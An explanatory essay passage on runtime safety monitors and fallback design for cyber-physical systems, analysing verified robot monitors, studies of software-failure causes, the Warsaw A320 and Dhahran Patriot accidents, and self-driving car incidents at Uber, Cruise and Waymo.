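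The equation for the tank would also fail in normal use, since no sensor is exact and a real valve never delivers exactly the flow requested. Engineers have to allow for some error, but they can choose where to allow it. One version of the tank model lets the level fall at any rate, because a leak can't cause an overflow.

### VeriPhy's robot

The derived formulas use real numbers, and somebody still has to turn them into a program. Rounding errors, like the one in the Patriot battery's clock, or overflow could then undo the guarantee. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) automated this step in *VeriPhy* and proved that it preserves safety.

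The VeriPhy program stores each quantity as a lower and an upper bound, both 32-bit whole numbers. Results too large for 32 bits become "infinity" instead of wrapping round to a small number. A comparison can be true, false or unknown. If a robot needs 55 mm of free space and the bounds on the free space are 54 and 56 mm, the result is unknown, and the program uses the fallback. CakeML, a compiler with a correctness proof, translates the program into processor instructions.

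Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a small wheeled robot that measured distance with a laser and had a top speed of 25 cm/s. Each control cycle took up to 220 milliseconds, enough time for the robot to travel 5.5 cm, so the monitor allowed full speed only when at least 5.5 cm ahead was clear. In each trial the robot started 75 cm from an obstacle. One main controller stopped in time, and the monitor never intervened. Another was designed to speed up near the obstacle. The fallback took over at about 4.6 cm, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. The first reading under the 5.5 cm limit can be well below it because the robot travels about 5 cm between readings.

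In simulation, the monitor also detected obstacles that moved towards the robot and disturbances larger than the model allowed. The fallback then stopped the robot safely, but no theorem guaranteed this. When the check on the plant fails, the verified program leaves its control loop and runs unproved recovery code.

The trials show that the checks run fast enough on cheap hardware and don't stop the robot needlessly. They don't give a failure rate. The proof assumes that sensor readings are exact, while the real laser was off by up to 3 cm and detected only about 94 percent of obstacles. A safety margin of about 3 cm covered the measuring error, but no margin helps when the laser misses an obstacle. The proof also assumes that the untrusted controller can't overwrite the monitor's memory and that the solver used for arithmetic in the proofs is correct.

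In Muehlhauser's interview, Platzer reports that his group's verified ground robot blocked dangerous commands in simulation, long before a collision could occur. He argues that robots need safe responses that engineers have verified beforehand, since a correct decision is useless if the robot takes half an hour to reach it.

### An unconscious pilot and learned controllers

Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft was flying at over 400 knots and fell from above 17,000 to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice told the student to pull up, and his instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft, but he couldn't hear either. At the instructor's third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System took control,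 rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force had begun fitting the system in autumn 2014.

The design resembles Simplex, with the pilot as the main controller. The pilot can't be verified but doesn't need to be, because the system monitors only the aircraft and the ground and acts when a collision is about to happen. Pilots would soon resent a system that intervened early, so the switching rule has to act late but still safely. One rescue shows that the approach works outside the laboratory, in a case where every warning had failed, but it can't show how often such a system acts wrongly or fails to act.

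Learned controllers are hard to verify because engineers can rarely say what a large neural network will do in every state. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the monitor and fallback doesn't become harder as the main controller grows more complex. Engineers also don't have to repeat that work when they change the main controller, which helps if they retrain it often. They still want some independent confidence in the main controller, so they use run-time assurance in addition to ordinary testing.

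The fallback can be a learned controller too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that a system of this kind tests a proposed sequence of commands and, if the test takes too long, follows a stored safe sequence. For the car, the stored sequence could be full braking until it stands still, so a late answer would no longer leave the brakes to a default value.

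Mestres and colleagues note that engineers commonly put a safety filter around a controller during training. One use of their formula is to make the filter fast enough for many simulations in parallel. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing methods for designing backup controllers for systems whose main controller uses AI, because these methods set no deadline for correcting a dangerous course. A backup could therefore steer a car back into its lane too late to avoid a lorry.

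### What the car can learn about a wet road

On a wet road where the tyres allow only 5 m/s², the braking car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, but its model still uses 8 m/s², which gives 25 m. If the lorry comes into view at 30 m, it is beyond the model's stopping distance but within the real one.

A monitor can't detect anything wrong until the car brakes, because the car covers a metre in every 50-millisecond cycle, as the model predicts for both wet and dry roads. Gentle braking doesn't reveal a problem either. If the car slows at 3 m/s² for a bend, the wet road provides enough grip, and the monitor's data show only that the tyres can deliver at least 3 m/s².

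If the car brakes fully as soon as it detects the lorry, its speed after one cycle should be 19.6 m/s but is actually 19.75 m/s. If each speed reading may be off by 0.1 m/s, the difference between two readings may be off by 0.2 m/s, so the monitor has to tolerate a discrepancy of up to 0.2 m/s. The 0.15 m/s shortfall in braking is within that tolerance, so a monitor that compares only successive readings raises no alarm in this cycle or any later one. A monitor that compares readings two cycles apart finds a shortfall of 0.3 m/s and raises the alarm after a tenth of a second.

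By then the collision is unavoidable. The brakes are already fully on, so the fallback cannot brake any harder, and the car hits the lorry at 10 m/s about 1.9 seconds after the alarm. If the neural network had ignored a lorry in plain view, Simplex would have started braking at 26.3 m and the car would have hit it at 11.7 m/s.

A better sensor would hardly change this. A shortfall in braking appears only when the car tries to brake harder than the road's grip allows, and by then it is already braking as hard as it can. If a stop needs more grip than there is, a car that can only brake will always detect the low grip too late for that stop when it relies on detecting it this way.

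The monitor can still prevent the next crash. Suppose the car braked fully at a traffic light two minutes earlier, with plenty of room, and slowed at 5 m/s² instead of 8. The monitor raises the alarm then, and the car replaces 8 with 5 in its model. If the car can detect obstacles 30 m ahead, it must now drive no faster than √(2 × 5 × 30), or 17.3 m/s (62 km/h). At that speed it stops just short of the lorry. If it detects the lorry from far off while still travelling at 20 m/s, the decision module switches at 41.4 m instead of 26.3 m, which also leaves enough room to stop.

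The engineer then has to decide how long to rely on the evidence from the traffic light. The road may dry out, in which case the car is slow for no reason, or the next bend may be icy. Other evidence can arrive sooner, such as rain on the windscreen, the temperature, or slight wheel slip as the car accelerates. In their 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer treat wheel slip as a disturbance between the command and its physical effect. The car can't measure the disturbance directly, so the monitor has to infer it from quantities such as speed and position.

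A prediction monitor doesn't need to detect the wet road. If the engineer specifies that braking may fall short of the model's 8 m/s² by up to 3 m/s², the monitor always assumes 5 m/s², and the car stops in time even on a wet road where it has never tested its brakes. On a dry road, this assumption limits a car with 30 m of visibility to 62 km/h, although 79 km/h would be safe.

### The models behind the monitor

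One objection is that the monitor and the fallback controller also depend on models. On the wet road, the switching distance of 26.3 m comes from the same false 8 m/s² as the rest of the design. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, accept this criticism of Simplex, which Sha helped to invent. They write that physical damage can change how the plant moves, so the set of states from which the fallback can recover may no longer be correct. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that Simplex guarantees safety only if the fallback and the decision module themselves run correctly. Ariane 5's standby unit ran the same software as the active one and failed first.

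Defenders reply that the models behind a monitor are much simpler, so engineers can test them more thoroughly. The car's fallback uses a formula with one physical constant, the car's maximum deceleration under braking, which a test driver can measure in an afternoon on wet and dry tarmac. Nobody can test a neural network in every traffic situation. The ground collision problem is even easier, because the terrain doesn't move and the same manoeuvre works almost everywhere.

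A monitor can also detect a problem that its designers never imagined. The radar echoes at Thule came from the rising moon, which moves far more slowly than a missile. A check on whether the echoes moved like missiles might have rejected them, even if the designers had never thought of the moon. But a monitor can still miss a problem that doesn't affect the quantities it measures.

Wang and colleagues answer the objection by extending Simplex. Their monitor continuously estimates how far the plant's motion departs from the model, and filters rapid fluctuations out of the estimate. The system switches to the fallback either when this estimate passes a threshold or when the state is about to leave the safe region. The fallback is designed for a range of plants. In one example, a cart balances a pendulum, and damage to the cart's wheels increases the friction.

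The extension needs assumptions too. The engineer must know in advance how large the departures can be, failures must not follow each other too quickly, and the sensors and actuators must keep working. A car with worn brakes would violate the last assumption. For a car with good brakes on a wet road, the first assumption means the engineer must know the weakest grip the car will meet. A figure of 5 m/s², chosen after measuring wet roads, covers rain, but the car will still slide on ice.

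## Where failures come from: the code, the machine or the model

Checking a car's program will not prevent the car from sliding on ice if its engineers never allowed for ice. Proofs about programs could prevent many accidents if most come from programming mistakes, such as a number that overflows its register, but few if most come from conditions the engineers left out. Defenders and critics of proof disagree partly about which cause is more common, and several studies have tried to count how many accidents come from each.

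### Errors that testers found before use

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors that testers found in the software of the space probes Voyager and Galileo. She selected those that could have had significant or catastrophic effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. For each, she asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake had led to it, and what weakness in the project had made that mistake likely.

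She found that in 52 percent of the Voyager errors and 47 percent of the Galileo errors, the software had the function it needed but performed it incorrectly. A proof against correct written requirements could catch such faults. The other errors were omitted operations (often a check that input data were reasonable), wrong values in a condition or limit, and faulty interactions with other components.

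Lutz found that the faulty interactions came mostly from poor communication between teams. The main cause of the other errors was that developers hadn't recognised or understood a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind involved a requirement that nobody had identified. A developer who misunderstands a requirement may write the same misunderstanding into a formal specification, and the proof will then succeed. If a colleague who understands the requirement writes the specification, the proof will fail and expose the mistake. We therefore can't tell from Lutz's percentages how many of these errors a proof would have caught.

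Lutz still recommended formal specifications, in addition to requirements in ordinary language. But a specification that is complete when engineers prove a program correct may later become incomplete. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that engineers of complicated embedded systems keep discovering requirements after the systems are in use.

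### Specifications and missing code

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents in which control systems failed. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the project stages at which the primary causes arose.

| Stage | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
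| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

HSE's *Out of control* (2003) attributes about five of its 34 incidents to design and implementation, the category that includes programming. Repeating a proof after every change might also have caught some of the 20 percent that arose after commissioning. But the sample is small, and the analysis dates from the 1995 edition, though HSE considers the findings still valid. The sample also may not be typical, because HSE wanted case studies that show how obvious defects could have been prevented.

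O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, describes a failure of specification in a water supply for firefighting. An alarm was meant to sound if the pressure fell, so that staff could switch to another supply. Somebody shut off the water by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe kept its pressure, so the alarm did not sound. A proof that the alarm sounds whenever the pressure is low would have been correct, but it would not have covered this failure.

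The most recent of the three studies, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, is by Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software. She sorted 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly and caused deaths, losses, delays or a close call. Nine tenths of them involved spacecraft, rockets, aircraft or missiles.

In 85 percent of the incidents the software produced a wrong output, and in 15 percent it stopped or lagged badly. A watchdog timer, which reacts when a program stops responding, cannot detect a plausible wrong command. Ariane 5 counts as a wrong output even though its inertial units had shut down, because the rocket kept steering by their diagnostic data. Prokop judged that restarting the computer would have cleared only 4 of the 55 problems. NASA now advises placing less confidence in restarts and more emphasis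 on complete requirements and tests of abnormal situations.

Prokop traced 58 percent of the errors to the code or its logic, 16 percent to stored data, 15 percent to sensor input and 11 percent to commands from operators. The 58 percent includes cases where code was missing because nobody had foreseen the situation. In her judgement, extra code could have averted 40 percent of all the incidents. Only 18 percent were programming mistakes in the usual sense, such as a typing error or a conflict between tasks running at the same time. None of the incidents came from a compiler or an operating system, so switching to formally verified ones such as CompCert and seL4 would probably have changed little.

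Her table of individual incidents allows a rough estimate of how many a proof could have prevented. Ten were programming mistakes, and another 21 came from missing code. Of the remaining 24, 12 came from wrong data or commands, one from sensor input, and 11 from logic that was present but wrong. A proof about the program might have caught the programming mistakes and the wrong logic, which together make up 38 percent of the 55 incidents.

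That figure could be too high or too low. Ariane 5 is among the ten, and its software would have passed a proof that assumed Ariane 4's trajectory. But a check for missing cases, like the one Heitmeyer and colleagues ran on the A-7 requirements, might have shown where some of the code was missing.

The breakdown by deaths differs from the breakdown by incidents. The table lists 403 deaths, of which 351 occurred in incidents with missing code and 33 in incidents with programming mistakes. But 346 of the 351 people died in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software responded to a faulty sensor in a way nobody had anticipated. Without those two crashes, programming mistakes would account for more than half of the deaths, so the totals are a poor guide to what will cause future deaths.

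The categories are also imprecise, as Prokop acknowledges. An earlier version of her study, *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (2023), covered 47 incidents and gave the share with missing code as 30 percent in the summary but 36 percent in the text.

### Errors that never reach the statistics

All three studies count errors that got past earlier checks, which can make coding errors look rarer than they are. Suppose a project team makes 100 coding errors and 20 errors about requirements. Reviews, tests and proofs remove 95 of the coding errors and 10 of the requirements errors. That leaves 5 coding errors and 10 requirements errors, so two thirds of the errors that can still cause an accident concern requirements, although coding errors were five times as common at the start.

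The studies support only the conclusion that projects which already check their code well have less to gain from checking it further. They can't show how many failures proofs have prevented, and a manager who saw only the accidents might wrongly decide that checking code is a waste of money. If the project then stopped checking, 100 coding mistakes would remain instead of five.

These studies also can't show how often the hardware is at fault. Lutz and Prokop collected only software errors, and HSE sorted incidents by project stage, so a broken sensor has no category of its own.

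Nancy Leveson of MIT studied spacecraft accidents and found several reports in which investigators implicated the software without examining how it had been developed. Anyone who classifies such an accident from its report has to guess whether a programmer made a coding error or followed a bad requirement.

Researchers can also study hazards before they cause accidents. NASA (2026) reviewed software hazards across several programmes, including the Orion spacecraft and the SLS rocket, and found that the same kinds recurred. Erroneous commands and bad input data were among the most common. This method doesn't depend on which accidents happened to occur, but it covers only hazards that somebody thought of.

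*Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* argues that people need to understand individual accidents as well as the numbers. Two well-documented accidents, at Warsaw and Dhahran, show how hard it can be to assign a failure to the code or the model.

### Nine seconds at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. For about nine seconds after the first wheels touched the runway, none of its braking systems worked. The aircraft ran off the end and hit an earth bank, and a pilot and a passenger died.

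Spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift, and thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft. Either can be dangerous if it deploys fully at the wrong moment in flight, so the A320's designers locked both until the aircraft was on the ground. The computer inferred this from the landing gear. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

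- The spoilers needed either both main shock absorbers compressed, with a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both main legs turning faster than 72 knots.
- The thrust reversers needed both main shock absorbers compressed.
- The wheel brakes, in their normal mode, needed the wheels on both main legs to exceed 80 percent of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated.

The crew had heard a warning of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and had increased their approach speed. They banked right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first, 770 m along the 2,800 m runway. With a strong tailwind behind it, the aircraft was moving over the ground at 170 knots (87 m/s).

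Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at an airspeed of 152 knots, about the speed at touchdown, the wings still carried 51.5 tonnes, leaving only 7.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both shock absorbers takes 12.6 tonnes, 6.3 for each. The wheels also weren't turning fast enough, because the tyres were sliding on a layer of water.

The left shock absorber compressed nine seconds after the right one, with 1,275 m of runway remaining. The spoilers and reversers then deployed, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later. According to the flight data in the University of Bielefeld's transcription of the report, the aircraft was still moving at 72 knots when it left the runway. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

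The investigators found no coding error in this logic. In the scheme of Gunter and colleagues, contact with the ground is hidden from the machine, which can measure only the shock absorbers and the wheels. The designers assumed that an aircraft on the ground would quickly have weight on both legs or turning wheels, but for nine seconds it had neither. Proving that the program followed its specification would not have exposed this false assumption. An attempt to prove that the brakes are available whenever the aircraft is on the ground would have failed, but only if engineers had allowed for a landing in which the wings still carry most of the weight.

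Leyman calculated that the logic works at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual let pilots add 15 knots, which left a margin of 8 for gusts. Lufthansa's manual let them add 20, which left 3. At Warsaw the aircraft was about 29 knots above the normal speed when it descended through 50 feet. The braking logic's safety therefore depended on a speed limit in a manual.

Different braking logic might have prevented the accident, but Leyman declined to name a single cause. He estimates that the aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 m, just short of the runway's end, if one main leg and the nose wheel had been enough to unlock the brakes, as on the Airbus A330 and A340. He estimates that it would have stopped sooner, after about 2,350 m, if the tyres had not been sliding on water, and after 2,225 m if the crew had landed with the wings level and kept within Lufthansa's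 speed limits.

The official report gives the crew's decisions as the cause and says that the aircraft's design also affected their actions. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) reanalysed the accident with a counterfactual test, in which a factor is a cause if the accident would not have happened without it, other things being as similar as possible. The braking logic passes this test, as do the runway's surface and the earth bank that the airport authority had built for radio equipment. The official conclusions list neither the surface nor the bank as a cause. A study that assigns each accident to a single category would have to choose among these causes.

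Prokop's 55 incidents include a Tupolev Tu-204 that overran a runway at Moscow in 2012, killing five of the eight crew. She attributes the accident to unanticipated landing circumstances combined with design features, and classes it as an "unknown unknown", meaning that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Warsaw isn't among the 55, but her description would also fit it, and the report on Warsaw had been available for 18 years when the Tupolev crashed.

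### Twenty hours at Dhahran

The Patriot battery at Dhahran seems a clearer case of a coding error, and Prokop classifies it as a programming mistake. GAO's figures for the clock error match a program that multiplies the count of ticks by one tenth, with the binary fraction cut off after 23 places:

0.1 × 2²³ = 838,860.8

The program keeps 838,860 and loses the 0.8, so each tick comes out short by 0.8/2²³, or about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, and the total shortfall is

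3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

The radar lost a Scud if its search area shifted by 50 percent or more. The Israeli data showed a shift of 20 percent in eight hours, and at that rate a battery would start to miss its targets after about 20 hours. Army officials didn't use the data to work out this limit. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews that very long run times could shift the search area, but didn't say how many hours counted as very long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud hit the barracks.

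More binary places would have prevented the failure, which is a good reason to blame the code. But the designers expected a battery to run for only a few hours, and even after eight hours the search area is off by just 55 m, so the battery can still track a Scud. An engineer could therefore have correctly proved that the clock was accurate enough for the expected runs. By that standard the code was adequate, and the mistake was the assumption about how long crews would run the battery.

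Such a proof would have required the engineer to write the assumption down, though it would not have corrected it. Calculating how long the clock stayed accurate enough to track a Scud would have given the 20-hour limit that the Army's warning lacked. The crew at Dhahran could then have known that their battery was long overdue for a restart.

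## Whether a safe fallback exists

Restarting the Patriot battery at Dhahran would have reset its clock but would also have put the battery out of action for 60 to 90 seconds. A restart or any other fallback helps only if the system can tolerate what happens in the meantime.

A safe state is a condition in which a machine does no harm. A fail-safe system enters its safe state when something fails. In a typical industrial press, a spring applies the brake and power holds it off, so the press stops if the computer, the cable or the electricity supply fails. Similarly, a train's brakes come on when the pipe that runs along the carriages loses pressure.

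An aircraft in flight has no safe state to fall back on, so it needs a fail-operational system, one that keeps working after a failure, though perhaps less well. Designers usually achieve this with several channels that can replace each other, which costs more and doesn't help if all the channels share the same fault. Ariane 5 also needed a fail-operational system, but its inertial units were fail-safe and shut down when they failed. That would have been harmless on a test bench, but in flight it left the rocket without guidance.

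The same machine can need different fallbacks at different times. An airliner can shut down at the gate but not in flight. A train can usually stop, but if there is a fire on board in a tunnel, it may be safer to drive out first.

A driverless car falls between a press and an aircraft because it can stop within seconds but may end up stopped in traffic. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that such cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure what to do. Several well-documented failures show the limits of this policy.

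### One second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

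The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (just under 20 m/s). The software's classification of her changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when it could no longer steer around her.

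Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software first withheld braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert her at the start of that second. Afterwards, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually.

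The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The procedure had the same flaw as the rule "never hit the obstacle", which treats an impact at 8.9 m/s as no better than one at 20 m/s.

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the woman when the emergency began. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond. Braking at about 9 m/s², which the tyres could deliver on that road, would have stopped the car just short of her. But the software also let braking increase by only 5 m/s² each second. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph even without the one-second delay.

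The car already had a better fallback, Volvo's standard emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered, and because the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. In 17, the car slowed enough for her to get out of the way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

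Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times, though the NTSB doesn't say whether unnecessary braking caused any of them. But at 20 m/s a car travels 20 m during a one-second delay, and the car in the earlier examples needs only 25 m to brake to a stop. After the crash Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. It also phased out the delay and let its software brake to soften a collision it couldn't prevent.

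### Moving off after a collision

Braking was the right response at Tempe, but the car braked too little. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, stopped after hitting a pedestrian but then started moving again. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

A human driver in the next lane hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, and the safest thing it could do then was stay where it was.

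However, its collision detection system had classified the crash as a side impact. The classification depended on what the car had been tracking just before the collision, and the car had lost track of the woman after the first driver hit her. She was also so close that the car's body hid much of her from its lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent, the car also had its own position wrong. Together, these errors led it to continue instead of making an emergency stop.

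So about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi started moving again to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. Such a manoeuvre is meant to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk isn't guaranteed to be minimal.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Pulling over is sensible after a side scrape, because a car left in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Here it was disastrous because the car chose to pull over based on the same faulty picture of its surroundings that had made a fallback necessary.

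A much simpler check ended the manoeuvre. The woman's body was holding the car back, so the left front wheel spun much faster than the car was moving. The software detected the wheel slip and slowed the car to a stop, although it still hadn't detected anyone underneath. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Defenders of run-time monitors argue that a monitor can detect a problem its designers never imagined, and this one did, though only after several seconds.

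Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including any under the car. He suspects that Cruise's design was partly a reaction to public criticism of taxis that had stopped and blocked traffic.

### A thousand cars waiting for an answer

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had the opposite problem two years later. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply.

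In a filing to a state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that this worked without notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars stayed at the dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service an hour later. Between noon and 11 pm, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo said some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

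These stops may have been safe for the passengers, but not for everyone else. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a public hearing, reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. A city official told KTVU, a local television station, that dispatchers had called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and spent long periods on hold.

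Such a system can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. They can keep up with 39 requests a minute, but at 50 the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits seven and a half minutes for a worker. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many cars it has per remote worker.

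The designers of the fallback assumed that few cars would need help at once. Ariane 5's designers made a similar assumption about its two inertial units, but in both cases a single cause affected everything at the same time. The stopped cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent.

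Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. Both changes reduce the need for the fallback in a power cut. They would help less with an unforeseen event that again made all the cars request help at once.

### Driving into a closed lane

"Stop when unsure" also works only if the car detects that something is wrong. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless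 freeway rides in all its other markets. The company says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in April and May. A passenger in one of the May incidents said his car sped up among the construction signs while police followed it. The November incidents happened after Waymo had made its corrections.

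Even a car that detects the problem has a harder choice on a freeway than on a city street. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a driver behind it who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 96 m to stop. A car stopped in a lane just beyond a bend may therefore be in more danger than one that keeps moving. The hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop, but roadworks may have closed it.

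### Waymo's overall record

These incidents are a poor guide to how the cars usually perform. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. The figures cover 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
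| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Independent researchers have reached a similar result with less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It found that the cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. The second figure varied by city: 76 percent fewer in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was relatively small.

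This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers would over the same distance. But the freeway incidents and the power cut hardly affect these numbers. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so it leaves out a blocked ambulance or a drive through a construction zone that hits nobody. The human figures exclude freeways. The California regulator and the company can therefore both be right.

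The data also contain a hint about the risk of stopping. Rear-end collisions account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and show the smallest improvement over human drivers, at 48 percent. Some may have happened because a Waymo braked where a human wouldn't have, but the published totals don't show which vehicle hit which, or why.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned in Sataua's article that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from past miles may not apply to the current cars. An overall safety record can also distract from a particular fault. Cruise's record didn't make its cars any safer the next time they misclassified a collision and pulled over, but Koopman reports that the company's chief executive cited that record, and called the dragging an extremely rare event, to justify keeping the fleet on the road.

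### Handing control to a person

Many systems use a person as the fallback. IIHS explains the industry's levels of automation. At Level 2, which covers the systems carmakers now sell widely, a driver must watch the road all the time. At Level 3, the driver can do something else but has to take over when the car alerts them. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, which needs no human supervision under the conditions they are designed for.

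The Tempe car's data show that about 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the operator that its software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. A car at 20 m/s travels 60 m in that time. If it then needs 25 m to stop, the alert has to come at least 85 m before the obstacle, which is more than four seconds away at that speed.

One operator's response is little evidence about people in general, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure. Someone who took over in one second would still need the alert 45 m, or 2.25 seconds, before the collision. The software at Tempe couldn't sound an alert until it recognised the emergency, and it recognised it only 1.2 seconds before the collision. Even this faster person would not have had enough time to stop if the alert had sounded at once instead of a second later.

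An operator who is already watching the road doesn't need an alert. The NTSB calculated that the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, with the pedestrian in view about 74 m ahead. The operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. But a video was streaming on her phone, and she had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

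The NTSB gives the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but it also calls such distraction a typical effect of relying on automation and blames Uber for not guarding against it. The IIHS also warns that supervising automation is monotonous and tires people's attention. Better automation can make this worse, because the operator has less to do between the moments when she is needed. Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

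Remote staff have the same problem with time. Cruise's staff were connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it had been dragging the woman for up to three seconds. Five seconds would have been soon enough if the taxi had stayed where it was. Koopman argues that a supervisor in the car could have prevented the dragging. This is more plausible than expecting a supervisor to rescue a car travelling at 20 m/s, because the taxi had already stopped and the supervisor only had to keep it there.

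A person is a reasonable fallback when the machine can wait safely for an answer. Otherwise, the machine needs an automatic response for the time before the person takes over.

### What a fallback has to know

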